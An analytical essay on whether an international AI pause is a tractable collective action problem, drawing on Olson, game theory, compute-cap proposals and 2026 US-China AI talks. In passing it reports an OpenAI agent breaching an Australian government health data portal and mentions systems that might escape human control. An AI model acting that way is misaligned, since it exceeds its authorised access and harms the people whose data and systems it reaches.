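# Group size and the logic of collective action applied to an AI pause

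## What would an AI pause between governments involve, and who would have to join?

An AI pause is an agreement to stop training or developing AI systems beyond a stated limit for a time. A company could pause alone, and a government could order its companies to pause. Most proposals involve several governments, however, because a state that stopped alone would leave its rivals free to continue. A pause is therefore a collective action problem, in which the members of a group share an interest but each has a reason to leave the work to the others. The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups overcome this problem more easily than large ones. Russell Hardin, Elinor Ostrom and other political scientists replied that the number of members matters less than how much they differ and what institutions they build.

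The dispute matters for AI because the most capable systems need very large concentrations of advanced chips ("frontier AI compute"), and few governments have these on their territory or have companies that own them. The number depends on what the governments would be agreeing to and on how one counts.

### A cap, a halt or a slowdown

Advocates of a pause have put much of their technical work into a cap on training compute, the processing power used to train a model. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as additions. Under a cap, nobody may train a model with more than a stated number of FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a scheme. One of its authors belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, so they write as advocates. Governments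 would first set rules on how many chips factories may make, who may buy them and how large a training run may be. The rules would be enforced at the point of sale, through licences and identity checks on buyers, and in the hardware, through chips with built-in limits. Auditors would then check supply chains and computer logs for breaches. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the hardware limits in particular are not ready for use, and they do not assume that the political will exists.

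Al Ramiah and colleagues note that proposals for regulation often cite 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run or 10²⁰ FLOP per second for the speed of a cluster. These two limits would affect very different sets of countries. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training in 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand H100s would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, while a cluster rated at 10²⁰ FLOP per second needs about a hundred thousand. Many middling states could buy or rent ten thousand chips, but far fewer have a site with a hundred thousand, so more governments would have something to give up under a lower cap.

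A halt at a capability level would instead stop development once a model could do some stated thing, such as carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. This form appeals because it targets the danger itself, whereas compute is only a proxy for it. Al Ramiah and colleagues object that tests for dangerous capabilities find only the dangers the testers thought of. A compute cap also applies before training begins, whereas a capability test can be run only once somebody already has the model.

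But a fixed cap becomes less restrictive over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every year, then after three years a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow performance that had once taken 8 × 10²⁵. Under the proposal, an expert panel would revise the cap. The proposal cites the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its FLOP threshold without the full approval of Parliament. To choose the new number, the panel would use broad capability tests to measure how much less compute a given score now takes. So even with a compute cap, governments would eventually need to agree on tests.

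The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, are at an early stage of agreeing on which dangers a pause would address. According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from 玉渊谭天, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, the two countries must first settle what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a severe loss of control. A halt to capability development could not start until both questions were answered.

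Finally, governments could agree on a slowdown, which lets the limit rise, but more slowly than compute would otherwise have grown. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. If states held that growth to a doubling each year, the largest training run after three years would be 8 times today's, compared with about 92 times at the old pace. A slowdown requires less of each member, so it may be easier to agree on. It is also harder to police, because inspectors have to check compliance with a limit that keeps changing, and a state that slightly exceeds it can claim to have misjudged the schedule. Strictly speaking, a slowdown is weaker than a pause, though people who call for one often mean the other.

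### Free riding and two small games

If a pause lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe, it would do so for every state, including any that kept training AI models. The lower risk would therefore be a collective good, meaning a benefit that can't feasibly be withheld from any member of a group once it exists. A state that kept training would be free riding, because it would enjoy the benefit without helping to provide it.

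Suppose there are *n* states. Each state that pauses loses *c*, and its pause gives every state, including itself, a benefit *b*. A state that pauses alone gains *b* and loses *c*, so it will refuse if *b* is smaller than *c*. If all of them pause, each has a net gain of *nb* − *c*, which is positive if *nb* is larger than *c*. With five states, a loss of 10 and a benefit of 4, a state that pauses alone has a net loss of 6, while a joint pause leaves each state with a net gain of 10, so all five would like a joint pause even though none has a reason of its own to start.

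With two states, this becomes the prisoner's dilemma. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first, and payoffs range from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by continuing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 2 instead of 1 if B continues. B faces the same choice, so both continue and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Promising to pause does not help, because each side would still gain by breaking its promise.

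Swapping the two highest payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma gives a state 4 when both pause and 3 when it continues while the other pauses. It still gets 2 when both continue and 1 when it pauses alone. This is a trust game, also called an assurance game or stag hunt. Each state now prefers to pause if the other does, and continues only for fear of pausing alone. If *p* is state A's estimate of the chance that state B will really pause, pausing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A pauses if *p* is above one half. If pausing alone is disastrous, worth −5 instead of 1, *p* must be above seven-eighths. Inspections can give A that confidence in a trust game. In a prisoner's dilemma, confidence that the other side will pause only makes cheating safer, so an agreement also needs penalties.

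Which game governments are in depends on how they weigh a lead against a disaster. Suppose government B has paused. If government A continues, it gains an advantage worth *W* but adds a probability *r* of a catastrophe that would do it harm *L*. A prefers to join the pause if *rL* is larger than *W*. If the catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as the lead is good, an added risk of just over 0.1% is enough. Two governments with the same interests can therefore be in different games because they disagree about *r*. A single sceptical government can also prevent the pause. If B thinks the risk is negligible, it continues whatever A does, and A, knowing this, continues as well.

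A pause is easier to sustain if the states in the table choose repeatedly. Suppose that each values the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one, and that both return to racing permanently once either catches the other cheating. If cheating stays hidden for *m* rounds, each state does at least as well by keeping the pause as long as *d* to the power *m* is at least one half. At *d* = 0.9, the pause survives if inspectors expose cheating within six rounds, but not if they take seven. This assumes that cheating can be punished in a later round. A government that expects the first state across some threshold to win permanently would not be deterred by later punishment, so the one-shot table still applies to it.

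### Four ways to count the group

The shortest list of governments that would have to join includes only those of states that host frontier compute. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers. As of March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of the dataset's total computing performance, China about 15%, and all other countries together about 10%.

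These shares are uncertain because the data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and Chinese operators disclose less than American ones. If a Chinese system was only half as likely as any other to enter the dataset, correcting for that would lower the American share to about 65% and raise the Chinese share to about 26%. The two countries would still rank first and second, with about nine-tenths of the total between them, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. The data also leave out smaller clusters, and companies have built a great deal since March 2025.

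*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of the University of Oxford, gives a longer list of countries. It found that the large cloud companies offer AI chips for rent at sites in a little over thirty countries. Its method counts small and vast sites alike, and it misses the private clusters on which some AI companies train. It is therefore less useful than Pilz and colleagues' method for showing where training happens now, but more useful for showing where training could move if the two big hosts stopped.

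Counting by owner gives a different result, because companies own most of these machines (about 80% of the performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, up from 40% in 2019) and American companies own many that are abroad. If a government can speak for its companies, the US government's reach therefore extends beyond its territory. Neither count shows who is using the chips. A data centre in Malaysia may belong to an American company and train a Chinese customer's model, but datasets that count by host country attribute it to Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in third countries. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, with an exemption for companies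 headquartered in the United States. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, confirms the aim of the rule but does not list the countries.

The two counts may also converge. At a press conference on 20 November, President Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres overseas, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If he held to that, hosting and ownership would both concentrate further in the United States.

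The list of states that control the chip supply is different and slightly longer. Nvidia and its main American rivals design most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. South Korean and Japanese companies supply much of the memory, materials and tools. These companies fall under five governments, and most of the other four do not recognise Taiwan as a state. Several of the five host little frontier compute, but each could obstruct a regime that works through the chip supply.

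It is doubtful whether China belongs on this list of chip suppliers. The most advanced Nvidia chip it may buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier product, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Chinese buyers were ordering few of them while they built their own "chip stack". He thought that China was "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reports. Both Bessent and Trump have reason to overstate the American lead, but Trump acknowledged on the same day that China would develop its own chips if the United States refused to sell, according to Global Times. A list of suppliers that leaves out China will therefore go out of date.

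The longest list of participants includes every state, since a catastrophe would not be confined to the countries that train models. Smaller harms already cross borders. Australia's government found that an agent from the American company OpenAI, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, the US state broadcaster. Most of the 193 members of the United Nations have no frontier training to stop. They would benefit from a pause without giving anything up, which makes them free riders in the textbook sense, though hardly blameworthy ones. They can contribute by refusing to host the training that others have stopped.

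The group has two members if governments are counted by hosting or ownership, about five if they are counted by supply, with China a likely sixth, and 193 if they are counted by exposure. The relevant number depends on the form of the pause. A cap that binds only the largest clusters might start with two governments. A halt at a given capability level would have to cover anyone who can reach that level cheaply, and that number grows as algorithms improve.

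### Where governments stood in November 2026

Much of the public pressure for a slower pace in 2026 came from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies bring in outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. He immediately committed Anthropic to bringing in evaluators, but no company can deliver cooperation between countries. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay about the loss of human control, and that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it with a call to "pause advanced AI development with urgency".

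Trump's position is close to the opposite. According to VOA, he said at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States was against "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, and called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that need watching. He calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. A day after meeting Xi, he said that the two countries could set up safeguards together, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times, citing CBS News.

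Taken at face value, these remarks fit neither game, because both assume that each state would rather see everyone pause than everyone continue. A government that thinks the technology almost wholly good, and expects to win the race, may prefer that everyone continue. Game theorists call this a deadlock. Group size then makes no difference, because there is no common interest for even a small group to secure. The talk of joint safeguards suggests that Trump does see a shared interest, but in a narrower area than training.

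The talks with China have kept to that narrower field. 秦 (2026), in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, reported on 24 September from a briefing by China's commerce ministry that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their trade negotiations. Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed on a regular dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and on a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for using the channel, or what each side would have to disclose.

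Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that breaks into computers in either country. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Neither side would have to give up a training run for any of this. Such a channel might still help a later pause, because states in a trust game need practice at believing each other.

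Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. That exchange would lay modest groundwork for a capability test. The export rule on rented chips came out three days before the leaders met.

When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, their main result on AI was an oral agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to what Bessent told CNBC afterwards. He added that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reports. The agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed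 to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. Chinese reports partly support Bessent's account. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the official Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. Neither account, as these newspapers give it, mentions a limit on training.

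The exchange the two sides had promised for November seems to have been a separate, later event. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on a Taiwanese news site, dates it to 27 November, which no other outlet has confirmed. On 24 November, 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still had a caption that listed the next dialogue for that month. Abiri wanted the talks to turn to what developers must do before they release a system. Hopes for the round were low. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations would allow, because China is still close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. The Straits Times quoted Chan as calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

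## Why did Olson expect small groups to cooperate more easily?

The belief that small groups cooperate more easily comes largely from Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If two governments could agree on an AI pause more easily than six, and six more easily than 193, then anyone who wants a pause should keep the group as small as possible. Most of the book is about labour unions, farm organisations and business lobbies, with only passing mention of alliances of states, but its first chapter sets out a general theory of which groups obtain the things their members want in common.

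Olson argued that people with a common interest won't necessarily organise to pursue it, even if they are all rational. Many political scientists of the time assumed they would. He compared such groups to firms in a competitive market. Every firm would like a higher price, which requires the industry to produce less. But a single small firm that cuts its output has no noticeable effect on the price and just sells less, so every firm keeps producing and the price falls. States have the same difficulty. Although they can appeal to patriotism and they provide law and order, no major modern state has funded itself through voluntary contributions.

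### When one member will pay for everybody

Olson's own illustration is a group of property owners who lobby for a rebate on their property tax. Let *V_g* be the value of the rebate to the whole group, and *C* the cost of the campaign that wins it. Owner *i* receives *V_i*, so her share of the group's gain is *F_i* = *V_i*/*V_g*. An owner with a tenth of the taxed property has a share of one tenth. If she runs the campaign alone, her net gain is *V_i* − *C*. Since *V_i* equals *F_i* × *V_g*, she comes out ahead when *F_i* × *V_g* is larger than *C*, or

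*F_i* > *C*/*V_g*.

Suppose the rebate is worth 120 to the owners combined and the campaign costs 30. *C*/*V_g* is then one quarter, so any owner with more than a quarter of the property gains by paying for the whole campaign. The table shows what happens as more owners divide the same property equally.

| Number of equal owners | Share of each | Gain to each | Net gain from paying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
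| 2 | 1/2 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 30 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 24 | −6 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 12 | −18 |

In every row the campaign is worth 90 more to the group than it costs, but with five or more equal owners nobody will run it alone. How the property is divided also matters. If one of ten owners holds half of it, she gains 60 from the rebate and comes out 30 ahead after paying for the whole campaign, the same as in a group of two equal owners. Olson therefore expected unequal groups to do better than equal groups of the same size.

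The example depends on ten owners sharing the same total as two. If each newcomer gained as much as the existing members did, *V_i* would stay the same and nobody would become less willing to pay. Olson admitted this in a long footnote about a small group that millions of people join without raising the cost of supplying the good. He thought such cases were very rare, and that the enlarged group would still get only a tiny fraction of what it wanted. A pause could be a more serious exception than he had in mind, because protecting one state from a catastrophe doesn't obviously leave less protection for another.

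A group can end up with nothing even if a member is willing to pay. With two equal owners, the one who pays gains 30 and the one who waits gains 60, so each would rather the other paid. If both wait, neither gains anything. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. Olson accepted that both might wait but thought it unlikely that the members of a group would keep making the same mistake forever.

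### Why small groups still supply too little

Whether a member supplies any of the good and how much she supplies are separate questions. Let *T* be the amount. Owner *i* keeps adding to it while her share of the extra gain is larger than the extra cost, and stops when

*F_i* × d*V_g*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*,

where d*V_g*/d*T* and d*C*/d*T* are the rates at which the group's gain and the cost rise with *T*. The group would do best by going on until the two rates were equal. Since *F_i* is less than one, the owner stops sooner.

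Suppose one of two equal owners has paid for the campaign, and expanding it would cost another 40 and add 60 to the rebate, which they share equally. Together they would gain 20, but whoever paid the 40 would get back only 30, so neither owner expands the campaign.

The two owners can solve this by splitting the extra cost. If each pays 20 and gains 30, both will agree to the bigger campaign. Olson showed that members acting voluntarily will supply the right amount only if each one's share of any extra cost equals her share of the extra benefit. When the good comes in small increments, any other split leaves somebody paying more for the last increments than she gets from them, so she stops early. His example was a tenant farmer who buys all the fertiliser but gives the landlord part of the crop. If the landlord takes half, the tenant stops buying once another bag costs more than half the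 value of what it adds to the harvest.

By the same reasoning, the largest member can end up paying a disproportionate share of the cost. In the group of ten, the owner with half the property pays all 30, while the other nine pay nothing and receive 60 between them. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones. He suggested that it might explain why large countries bear outsized shares of the costs of the United Nations and NATO. The large owner can't easily bargain for contributions, because if she threatened to cancel the campaign, the others would know that she had the most to lose.

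### What "size" stands for

A smaller share for each member explains why nobody in a larger group will pay the whole cost, but not why the members fail to split it. Five equal owners could pay 6 each for a rebate worth 24 each, and each would end up 18 better off. Olson needed a different mechanism to explain why larger groups fail to do this, namely whether anybody notices when a member stops paying.

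If one of the five owners stops paying, the bill for each of the others rises from 6 to 7.50. They will notice, and they may drop the campaign. If the chance that they do is *p*, stopping is worth 24(1 − *p*) to the owner and paying is worth 18, so she keeps paying if *p* is above one quarter. With a thousand equal owners, each pays 0.03 for a gain of 0.12, and the threshold, which always equals *C*/*V_g*, is still one quarter. But one owner's withdrawal now adds only 0.00003 to each of the other bills. Nobody will react to that, so *p* is practically zero and she stops. The threat needed to keep members paying is no stronger in a larger group, but it is much harder to believe.

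Olson thought that unselfishness would make no difference here. A farmer who cared only about other farmers would still have no reason to grow less, because his sacrifice wouldn't raise the price by a detectable amount. Olson seems to overlook that a benefit too small for one person to detect may still be large in total when a million people receive it. A farmer who really cared about the others would consider that total.

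How noticeable a member's contribution is depends on information as well as numbers. Olson defined it by what a group's members know about each other, and accepted that a group could publicise who had paid and who hadn't. By this definition, two governments that can't inspect each other's data centres might fail to cooperate, as he expected large groups to, while a dozen governments with good inspectors might succeed.

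Third, Olson argued that the total cost of organising rises as a group grows, though not necessarily the cost per member. Members have to find each other, bargain over who contributes what, and staff any body they set up. He also argued that a group has to meet some minimum cost before it gets any of the good. If every pair of members needed a separate agreement, two members would need one, six would need 15 and 193 would need 18,528. Real groups avoid most of this by meeting together, and some goods don't require everyone to join. A group that already meets for another purpose has also done some of the organising, as the United States and China had when they discussed AI during a round of trade negotiations in 2026.

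Olson lists the causes slightly differently. He counts the shrinking share of the benefit twice, once for a single member and once for any small subset of members who might contribute together, and he only indirectly includes whether members notice what others contribute. Russell Hardin later focused his criticism on that subset.

It matters to distinguish these mechanisms because they have different remedies. Inspections make a member's conduct easier to notice but don't increase its share of the gain. A standing secretariat makes organising easier, but it won't persuade a member to contribute if nobody would react if that member left.

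### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson classified groups by these incentives rather than by size. A privileged group has at least one member who would gain by paying the whole cost of the collective good. The groups of two and three equal owners are privileged, and so is the group of ten in which one owner has half the property. He presumed that a privileged group would get some of the good, possibly without any organisation.

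In an intermediate group, nobody would pay alone, but the members are few enough to notice who is contributing. Five equal owners form an intermediate group. They can get the rebate only if they coordinate, at least tacitly, and they may not manage it.

In a latent group, no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to any other member. A thousand equal owners would probably be a latent group, but no fixed number marks the point where a group becomes latent. Olson was certain that a latent group would get none of the collective good unless something other than the good itself made its members contribute.

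This last claim is nearly true by definition, because if nobody's contribution affects anyone, and members act only for the sake of effects, then nobody contributes. Evidence could refute only the claim that large groups in the real world are latent. Olson avoided a similar problem by refusing to define every group that succeeds as "small", which would have made his theory impossible to refute. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, argues that the number of privileged and latent groups in a society depends on politics, technology and culture as well as group size and economics.

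### Selective incentives

Large unions and lobbies exist, so Olson had to explain how they recruit members. His answer was the selective incentive, a reward or punishment that each member receives depending on whether she has contributed. Taxes work this way, because the state punishes people who don't pay. The incentive only has to be worth more to a member than her share of the cost. Among the thousand owners, a fine of 0.04 would be enough, since paying costs 0.03.

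Olson's *collective action* (2008), an economics dictionary entry that restates the theory, gives examples of organisations that lobby for everyone in a trade but that people join for something they would lose by staying out. Labour unions made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations collected most of their dues by deducting them from the rebates that farm cooperatives and insurance companies paid to their customers. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer journals, referrals and insurance to members only.

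Respect and friendship can also serve as selective incentives, since a group can shun one person and welcome another. Olson thought they worked mainly where members meet face to face, which gives small groups a further advantage. He observed that farmers usually give the highest status to the one who grows the most, although that farmer does the most to lower everyone else's price. A large group can still use social pressure if it is a federation of small groups, because each branch can press its own members.

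Someone has to pay for the fines or the journals before they can have any effect. Olson saw that a group can't pay for propaganda until it has organised, and may not organise until its members have heard the propaganda. A national government avoids this problem because it can already tax. Governments that wanted to enforce a pause on one another would have no such authority above them. They would have to use things they already control, such as access to advanced chips, and each would prefer that another government bore the burden of withholding them.

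### How much the theory says about small numbers

Olson wrote that the larger a group is, the less it will further its common interests. Taken literally, this means that two members do better than five and five do better than ten. But he was mainly interested in very large groups, and said he brought in small ones "mainly for purposes of comparison and contrast". His examples tend to compare a handful of people with thousands. He quoted the philosopher David Hume, who had made the same point in the eighteenth century. Hume wrote that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow they share but a thousand people never will, and he didn't discuss groups in between, such as ten neighbours.

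Olson's dictionary entry does cover groups of intermediate size. He compares identical members in groups of two, ten and a million, and says that the incentive to act falls steadily as the group grows. But he shows only that a member of a group of ten gets a tenth of the benefit of anything it does alone. This doesn't establish that ten members who can watch each other will bargain less successfully than five.

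The only figures in the book on groups this small come from studies of committees and experiments with boys. In one large bank, the researcher John James found that subgroups that took action had 6.5 members on average, compared with 14 for those that didn't. Subcommittees of the US Senate averaged 5.4 members and those of the House 7.8. Olson read these figures as support for his theory, but he also quoted the bank's secretary, who said committees should be small when the bank wanted action and larger when it wanted opinions. The bank had chosen the size to suit the task, so the figures can't show that small size caused the action. In A. Paul Hare's experiments, groups of five boys generally performed better than groups of twelve. This is better evidence because Hare set the sizes himself, but how well boys perform a task together is different from whether they will contribute to a collective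 good.

Even the contrast with large groups is now disputed. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2018) found that laboratory groups of up to 100 people could provide a public good in much the same way as small groups.

Olson called the result for an intermediate group indeterminate, since the group may obtain the good or "equally well may not". The shortest lists of the governments that would have to join a pause have two members or about six. If one of those governments would gain enough to bear the whole cost, the group is privileged whichever list is right. If none would, and each can see what the others are doing, the group is intermediate on either list, and the theory gives no firm reason to expect two governments to be more likely to agree than six. Two would have fewer bargains to strike, and each would have a larger share of the gain, but neither advantage guarantees an agreement.

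Olson added an appendix in 1971 that explains more explicitly how small groups fail. A member may hold out for better terms, and may threaten never to join unless the others give way. It sometimes has to carry out such threats to keep them believable. Bargaining also takes time, and the members lose something every day they go without the good. By the time they settle, circumstances may have changed enough for the bargaining to start again. Olson concluded that even small groups will often get too little of the good, if they get any.

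Olson is more hopeful in the dictionary entry, where he says that a sufficiently small group will normally obtain the good through voluntary cooperation if it has time for the necessary bargaining. Governments negotiating over AI may not have that time. If models improve faster than the talks advance, the limit under discussion may be out of date before anyone signs. The appendix suggests that the process could be shortened by a leader whom the members trust or fear and who can tell which of them are bluffing. Such a leader can sometimes find terms that leave everyone better off, though Olson warned that the bargains may still be too difficult or expensive to strike.

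## Is a pause the kind of good that Olson's claim covers?

Olson distinguished between kinds of collective goods. Property owners who lobby for a tax rebate welcome new members, while firms that want a higher price want fewer competitors. These two kinds of group need different numbers of participants and face different amounts of bargaining, so being small helps them in different ways.

### Lobbies and cartels

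Olson called a collective good inclusive if its supply grows with the group. Any number of people can join a lobby without reducing what the others get from the law it wins, and each newcomer can help with the cost. The benefit of an exclusive good is fixed, so the more one member takes, the less is left for the others. His example was the high price that firms get by restricting output. Customers will buy only so much at that price, so if one firm sells more, another must sell less.

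If five firms each sell 20 units at a profit of 2 per unit, each makes 40. If they form a cartel and cut their total sales from 100 to 80, the price rises and the profit per unit doubles to 4. Each firm now sells 16 units and makes 64. If one firm stays out and keeps selling 20, the other four must cut their sales to 15 each to hold the price. They make 60 each, and the outsider makes 80. If the outsider expands to 40 units, the others must cut to 10 each. They then make 40 each, the same as before the cartel, and the outsider makes 160.

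So firms want as few rivals in their industry as possible, but a cartel needs nearly all existing firms to take part. Olson saw that this lets each firm hold out. In the example, four of the firms gain 24 each from a complete cartel, so they could pay the fifth up to 96 to join and be no worse off. But any of the five could demand that much, and a cartel that adds 120 to total profits can't pay 96 to each of them. Olson expected such groups to bargain more and act together less often.

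A single holdout is less of a threat to a lobby. In the earlier example of five property owners, the other four would still gain from the campaign if one refused to pay. Olson noted an exception for goods that are only just worth their cost. If the campaign cost 115 and still brought each owner 24, five owners could pay 23 each, but four would have to pay 28.75 each, more than the 24 they would gain, so any one owner could stop the campaign by refusing to pay.

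The same members can form either kind of group, depending on what they want. Firms that try to keep competitors out of their market will welcome those same competitors as allies when lobbying for a tariff. Olson thought this explained why labour unions call for working-class solidarity but use apprenticeship rules to keep newcomers out of particular trades. Two governments that warn each other about AI incidents pursue a largely inclusive good, because a third could usually receive the warnings without making them less useful. If the same two governments agreed to stop training, they would be more like a cartel.

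### Where a pause resembles a cartel

The lower risk of catastrophe that a pause would bring is inclusive, since protecting one state takes no protection away from another. But to get it, states would have to give up the chance to lead in AI, which is exclusive because only one state can lead. A state that kept training could take the lead from those that stopped and still benefit from the lower risk. The members of a pause would have the same mixed feelings about newcomers as Olson's unions. They would want every state to sign, but they would want as few states as possible to be able to break the agreement.

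A holdout does more damage the faster it can expand. Olson observed that one holdout need not ruin a cartel if its costs rise steeply as it produces more, although it still takes something from the others. A state outside a pause would be short of chips. If its largest training run used a tenth of the compute of the largest pre-pause run, and its compute grew 4.5 times a year, the past rate for top models, it would catch up with the pausing states in about a year and a half. Starting from a hundredth, it would need about three years. States that paused for two years could therefore stay ahead of the weaker holdout but not the stronger one. Either holdout would catch up sooner if companies in the pausing states sold or rented out the chips they could no longer use for training.

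Some states would therefore have much more power to hold out than others. The United States and China could each take or extend a lead if the other stopped, so each could demand large concessions for joining. China, for instance, might ask the United States to end its export controls on chips. A state without frontier compute could threaten only to host other countries' training, which would usually win it much smaller concessions. The United States and China would have this power whether the treaty had two members or twenty.

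Holdouts may also be more patient when the agreement matters most. James Fearon's 1998 article *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* treats cooperation as a bargaining problem followed by an enforcement problem. States that care a lot about the future are easier to hold to a deal because they have more to lose from retaliation. But they have more reason to delay in the hope of better terms, since they will live with those terms for longer. In the repeated game described earlier, states that valued the next round highly could sustain a pause more easily, but by Fearon's reasoning they may take longer to agree on one.

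### Barrett's classes of global public good

Olson's distinction leaves open how much protection a partial pause would give. The economist Scott Barrett addressed this kind of question in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), which classifies global public goods largely by how countries' efforts combine to supply them. One country, or one group of countries, can supply a single-best-effort good. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe. A weakest-link good depends on the country that does least. Smallpox eradication was one, because the virus could have spread again from the last country that had it. An aggregate-effort good, such as a lower concentration of greenhouse gases, depends on all countries' combined efforts. Mutual restraint means countries refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons.

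A pause is a case of mutual restraint, since states would refrain from training. But mutual restraint describes what countries have to do, while the other three classes describe how their efforts combine, so a pause can belong to one of those as well. Which one depends on how dangerous each state that keeps training is. Suppose each such state has an independent probability *q* of causing a catastrophe that would affect everyone. If *j* states continue, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*j*.

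| States still training | Total risk if *q* is 2% | Total risk if *q* is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 99.999% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 99% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 90% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

When *q* is 2%, a pause is an aggregate-effort good, because each state that stops reduces the risk by about two percentage points whatever the others do. Even a partial pause is therefore worth having. When *q* is 90%, a pause is very nearly a weakest-link good, because the first four states to stop reduce the risk by only ten points in total, and the last reduces it by ninety.

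Someone who thinks any system beyond the limit would probably escape human control should therefore see little use in a treaty that leaves out one capable state. A partial treaty can look more promising to someone who mainly fears accidents and misuse, which grow more likely as companies build more systems. If the risk were proportional to compute, a pause by the United States and China would remove about nine-tenths of it, at least until other countries added compute of their own.

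A pause could be a single-best-effort good only if one state could stop all the others. Safety research might be one, though, if one country could discover how to build safe systems and the rest could copy the method. A pause meant to allow time for that research would have to last only until one country succeeded, so even a pause that some states violated might last long enough.

These classes also change the incentives to free ride. In the earlier example of five states, each state that paused gave up 10 and brought 4 to every state, so none would pause alone. If the pause were instead a weakest-link good, each state might receive 20 when all five paused and nothing otherwise. The total gain is the same, but a state that expects the other four to pause now gives up 10 to gain 20. It has no reason to free ride, because breaking the pause would destroy the benefit. The prisoner's dilemma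 has become a trust game, and the same would hold with fifty states, provided each still gained more than it gave up. However, the exclusive part of the good can bring the dilemma back, because a state would do better to break the pause if doing so gave it a lead worth more than 10.

### When one breach is enough

Even if no state wants to free ride, there is a reason to prefer small groups for a weakest-link good. If each of *n* states independently complies with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all comply is 0.9 to the power *n*, or 0.81 for two states, 0.59 for five and 0.35 for ten. For ten states to be as reliable as two, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.98.

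But *n* here is the number of states able to break the pause, which may be larger than the number that sign it. If ten states could train a dangerous system, a treaty between two of them would leave the other eight free to do so. So the calculation gives a reason to stop more states from acquiring frontier compute, but no reason to leave a state that already has it out of the treaty. A long list of members also does little harm if most of them have few chips and little temptation to break the pause. If two states each comply with a probability of 0.9 and eight others each comply with a probability of 0.999, the chance that all ten comply is still 0.80.

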